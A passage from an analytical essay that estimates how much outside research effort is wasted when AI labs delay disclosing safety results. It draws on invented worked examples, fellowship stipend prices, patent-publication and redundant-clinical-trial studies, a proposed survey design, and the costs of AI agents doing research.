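Suppose three people spend six months on a study, and a lab reaches the same result at the end of the second month. The team has four months left, so M is 12 person-months. The other values below are invented.

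| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results match and the team did not know (p) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Team would have changed course (c) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Share of work with no remaining value (s) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Avoidable person-months | 0.2 | 2.9 | 8.6 |

On the middle values, there is a 40 percent chance that the team wasted 7.2 person-months and a 60 percent chance that it wasted nothing. The middle answer of 2.9 person-months is an average over many such cases, and no single case would waste that amount.

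The high estimate is 48 times the low one. Changing one input at a time, with the others held at their middle values, shows which inputs cause the spread.

| Input changed | Range tried | Avoidable person-months |
|---|---|---|
| Results match and the team did not know | 0.5 to 1 | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| Team would have changed course | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 5.2 |
| Share of work with no remaining value | 0.3 to 0.8 | 1.4 to 3.8 |

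The chance that a team would have changed course matters most because it is the hardest input to estimate. An assessor can refine the estimated chance of a match by comparing the two results, but nobody can observe what a team would have done with information it never received.

The figure of 12 person-months is also uncertain, because it assumes the lab could have disclosed its result the day it got it. If the lab would have needed two months to check the result and write it up, the figure falls to 6 person-months, and every estimate based on it halves. Uncertainty about when the lab got the result also makes the figure uncertain.

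### Putting a price on it

Research fellowships provide a public price for a person-month. Anthropic offers its fellows $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $31,700 a month in total. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* lists the same stipend for the cohort starting in late September or October 2026. At that price, the middle estimate is about $91,000, the low one $5,700 and the high one $274,000.

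For its winter 2027 programme, MATS offers $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. At the combined maximum of $22,400 a month, the middle estimate falls to about $65,000, although this excludes the housing, meals and travel that MATS also pays for. When raising money for its 2026 programmes, MATS put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, or about $14,700 a month over twelve weeks. Either most fellows use much less computing than the maximum, or the $40,800 excludes some of the computing costs.

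The highest of these monthly prices is about twice the lowest, whereas the high estimate is 48 times the low one. Refining the price per month is therefore of little use until we know how many months to count.

A total for the whole field is even harder to estimate. The illustrative counts of hidden duplicates ranged from 0.25 to 32. The totals here assume that each duplicate was a certain match and that an outside team spent 12 person-months on it after the lab could have disclosed its work. The lowest count, combined with the low values for the other inputs, gives about two working days of avoidable effort. The highest count and values give 23 person-years.

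### Does earlier disclosure change what people do?

The best evidence on changing course comes from patents. Before late 2000, the American patent office normally kept an application secret until it granted the patent. The American Inventors Protection Act made publication after 18 months the default for applications filed from November 29, 2000. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu report in *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (2018) that this brought publication forward by about two years, so researchers could compare similar inventions that became public at different times.

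Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, counted how often examiners cited each patent as a reason to reject someone else's later claim. They compared patents filed in the month before the change with those filed in the month after, about 17,000 in all. Patents under the new rule blocked roughly 10 to 13 percent fewer later claims in the United States and 5 to 10 percent fewer in Europe. Two other methods mostly gave smaller effects, and the team reports a full range of 2.9 to 14.3 percent.

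Some inventors opted out of early publication. When Lück and colleagues matched those inventors' patents with similar ones from before the change, they found no significant effect. That makes it more likely that disclosure caused the drop, rather than something else that changed in late 2000.

Clancy notes that the large majority of conflicts happened anyway, so most did not occur simply because inventors couldn't find the earlier application. If an assessor took 0.1 from this study as the chance of changing course, the middle estimate would fall from 2.9 to 0.6 person-months.

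An estimate based on patents would probably be too low for AI safety. Engineers may never read a patent application, a legal document in a very large archive, while safety researchers tend to hear about a new paper on their topic within days. The patent law also didn't help inventors already at work in the 18 months before an application was published, whereas a lab could email the one team it knew was working on the problem.

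But there is reason to expect less change in AI safety. Inventors have a strong incentive to avoid work that others have already claimed, because a second inventor usually gets no patent, whereas a safety team that comes second can often still publish its result as concurrent work.

The patent study also measures claims rather than research. An applicant who reads an earlier application may have a lawyer reword the claims while the engineers carry on as before. Some evidence suggests that more than the wording changed. Lück and colleagues found that applicants also abandoned fewer blocked applications after the law, and Hegde and colleagues found that closely related patents overlapped less while distantly related ones overlapped more. But Lück and colleagues found no fall in research spending.

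The patent researchers did estimate the savings, but called the exercise speculative. If inventors did exactly the same research as before, the law saved only paperwork. In that case it avoided at least 490,000 official rejections over nine years, which at ten hours each comes to about 4.9 million hours. If inventors instead redirected 5 to 10 percent of their research, the savings would be billions of dollars a year. Even with millions of records and a sudden change in the law to study, the researchers couldn't tell which estimate was closer to the truth.

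### How medicine decides that a question is settled

Medical researchers have ways to identify, in hindsight, when further trials of a treatment became unnecessary. *Accumulating Research* (Clarke, Brice and Chalmers, 2014) describes one of them, cumulative meta-analysis, in which the analyst recalculates the combined result of all similar trials each time new results are published, to see when the answer became clear.

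*Meta-research evaluating redundancy and use of systematic reviews when planning new studies* describes a 1992 study in which Lau and colleagues reanalysed trials of a heart attack treatment. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown that the treatment reduced deaths. Another 25 trials enrolled 34,542 patients up to 1988 but did little except make the estimate more precise.

Jia, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials*, used a more cautious cutoff date. They studied 983 trials in mainland China that compared a standard heart attack treatment with a placebo or no treatment. They called a trial redundant if it was still recruiting patients a year after Chinese clinical guidelines had firmly recommended the treatment. The extra year gave researchers time to read the guidelines and stop. By this test, 775 trials (79 percent) were redundant.

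Of those, 144 had started recruiting before the cutoff. Jia and colleagues counted only the harm to patients after that date, and assumed that it occurred at a steady rate throughout the trial. The estimate of 12 person-months in the invented case similarly assumes that the three people worked at a steady pace. Real projects are less even, and an assessor who knows that most of the experiments were done early should lower the figure.

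The choice of date can matter a lot. For treatments that restore blood flow to the heart, the combined Chinese trials had settled the question by 1996, but the guideline that Jia and colleagues used came out in August 2010. For a lab's result, an assessor could use either the date when the lab's own records would have convinced a careful reader or the later date when the lab could have released a usable account. The later date suits this formula better because people can't act on evidence they haven't seen. Adding a month for the outside team to read the account and reorganise would cut the 12 person-months to 9.

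The study's dating method applies better to AI safety research than its numbers do. The Chinese researchers could have read the guidelines and went ahead anyway. Jia and colleagues suspect they did so partly because hospitals use publications to decide promotions, and they warn that some of the trials may be partly or wholly invented. Their study is a useful warning that disclosure doesn't always stop people, but it can't show how researchers would respond if they had been unable to see the earlier result and then learned of it.

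Most of the repeated trials also had little remaining value. All 775 concluded that the treatment was better, and the 2019 Chinese guideline cited none of them. A value of s close to 1 would be reasonable there. That value would usually be too high for a lab's held result, which may come from a few experiments that nobody outside has reviewed. The second study of a question adds much more than the twenty-sixth. A finding about one AI model may not hold for the next, so an outside team learns something by repeating the work on a newer model.

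### When the first result is secret

The outside team's work doesn't seem wasted if nobody outside the lab can read the lab's result. The formula accounts for this with a lower s, the share of the work that has no remaining value. How much lower depends on what the assessor imagines the lab doing instead.

If the lab had published its result in full, the outside paper would have added mainly confirmation, so an s of 0.6 is plausible. If the lab had instead told the team privately that it already had the answer, and the team had stopped, the public would have had no result. Almost all of the team's work was valuable compared with that outcome, so s and the avoidable effort are both close to 0. A team that understood this would also be less likely to stop, which lowers c.

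So the estimate of avoidable work for the same project can be 2.9 person-months or almost none. The larger figure estimates what the outside team lost because the lab did not publish, but the smaller one is the right figure for judging whether the team spent its time well, given that the lab had not published.

Publishing also takes time. If two lab employees need a month to write up the result, the lab spends 2 person-months to save an outside team 2.9. The net gain is small unless other people also use the write-up. A one-page note with the settings and main numbers might take the lab a couple of days and save nearly as much outside work.

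### Abandoned projects and rewritten papers

An estimate that starts from published papers misses the teams that gave up. Suppose two people work on a question for four months, then see a lab's paper and drop the project. The lab could have disclosed after their first month, so M is the 6 person-months they spent after that. They changed course once they knew, so c is close to 1. Work that nobody writes up keeps little value, so s is high. With 0.8 for p, 1 for c and 0.9 for s, the avoidable effort is 4.3 person-months, which is more than the middle estimate for the larger project that ended in a paper.

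Other teams keep going but have to reposition their papers. They rewrite the introduction, compare their method with the rival's and perhaps run new experiments to have something different to report. Three people doing this for three weeks spend about two person-months, which can be nearly as much as the rest of the avoidable effort. The assessor should add this time separately and leave out any work that improved the paper, such as a useful comparison of the two methods.

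A survey could capture both costs if it sampled projects and not papers. Fellowship programmes would be a good place to start because they know who began what. Anthropic says that over 80 percent of the fellows in its earlier cohorts produced papers, so up to a fifth did not. MATS has 631 alumni. The survey should ask about every project that a person started in a given period:

- how many people worked on it, and for how long
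- when they learned of overlapping work, from whom, and how far along they were
- whether they then stopped, narrowed the project, repositioned the paper or carried on
- how much time the change took, and what they did with any time they saved

Asking people what they would have done is less useful, because someone who has just lost four months to a rival will readily say that an earlier warning would have stopped them. If a third of the teams that heard of a rival midway stopped, a third is a better guess for c. That may still be low, since a team warned in its fifth month has more reason to finish than one warned in its second.

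The survey would have to be large. In other fields, 2 to 6 percent of projects overlap, and at that rate 300 projects would yield only 6 to 18 cases. Fellows are also an unusual group, because many have mentors at the labs who can warn them when a project would duplicate the labs' work.

### When AI agents do the research

Person-months are a sensible unit when researchers' time is the main cost of a project. For some safety research this is no longer true.

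In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents research how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents worked a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000 for computing and model use. Their best method recovered 97 percent of the performance lost to weak supervision. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which recovered 23 percent.

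One person working 40 hours a week would need more than four months to work 800 hours, but the run cost less than one month of an Anthropic fellow's stipend and computing. If an outside team repeated the entire run after the lab could have disclosed it, the middle values for p, c and s give a waste of about $4,300, not counting the time people spent setting it up. A lab is unlikely to finish a result during a project that lasts only five days, so in most cases either all or none of the run was avoidable.

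*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives an even lower price of roughly $4 an hour for its agents' model use, compared with the $150 an hour paid to its human researchers. The $4 excludes the computing for the agents' experiments, and an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a person's.

Repeating a known finding can cost very little. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover published results. OpenAI's Codex agent scored 41.9 out of 100 for a total of $2.21 in model use, and Claude Code scored 46.7 for $12.67. Because both scores are below 50, someone still has to check what the agents found, and that person's time may well cost more than the agents' work.

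These prices apply mostly to problems where a program can score the answer. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They expect the bottleneck to move from running experiments to designing good tests. If so, two groups that separately build the same test will still waste person-months, even if the experiments that follow are cheap.

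Many projects will combine human and machine effort. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that spent about ten weeks researching neural network design. Roughly 90 percent of that time went on training or waiting for computers. The project used about 2,400 GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips that train AI models) and tens of millions of tokens. A person supervised the agent for one or two hours a day while it was active, and stepped in occasionally. Even if it was active every day, the routine oversight came to less than one person-month. The paper does not claim that the process was cheaper than using a human researcher.

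For a project like this, M should list hours of human work, GPU-hours, the bill for the agents and elapsed time separately. The assessor can multiply each by the same p, c and s. Adding them requires a price for each, and a university team that waits weeks for GPUs will value a GPU-hour differently from a lab that owns thousands of GPUs.

Agents may also make duplication more common. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 98 percent of the methods that agents proposed against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) used the same basic training approach. Those agents were not independent, since they shared a literature survey and could read each other's results, but separate teams that give the same commercial model the same public papers may well get similar ideas. Wen and colleagues found that their agents quickly converged on a few approaches unless each started with a different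 one.

Experiments with agents could eventually replace some of the guesswork about changing course. Chen and colleagues gave their five agents a shared forum, partly to stop them from duplicating one another's work, and then ran the sycophancy task again without it. The agents closed 23.3 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score with the forum, and 17.1 percent without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance. With enough runs, this kind of comparison would directly measure how much less progress groups make on a fixed research budget when they can't see each other's results.
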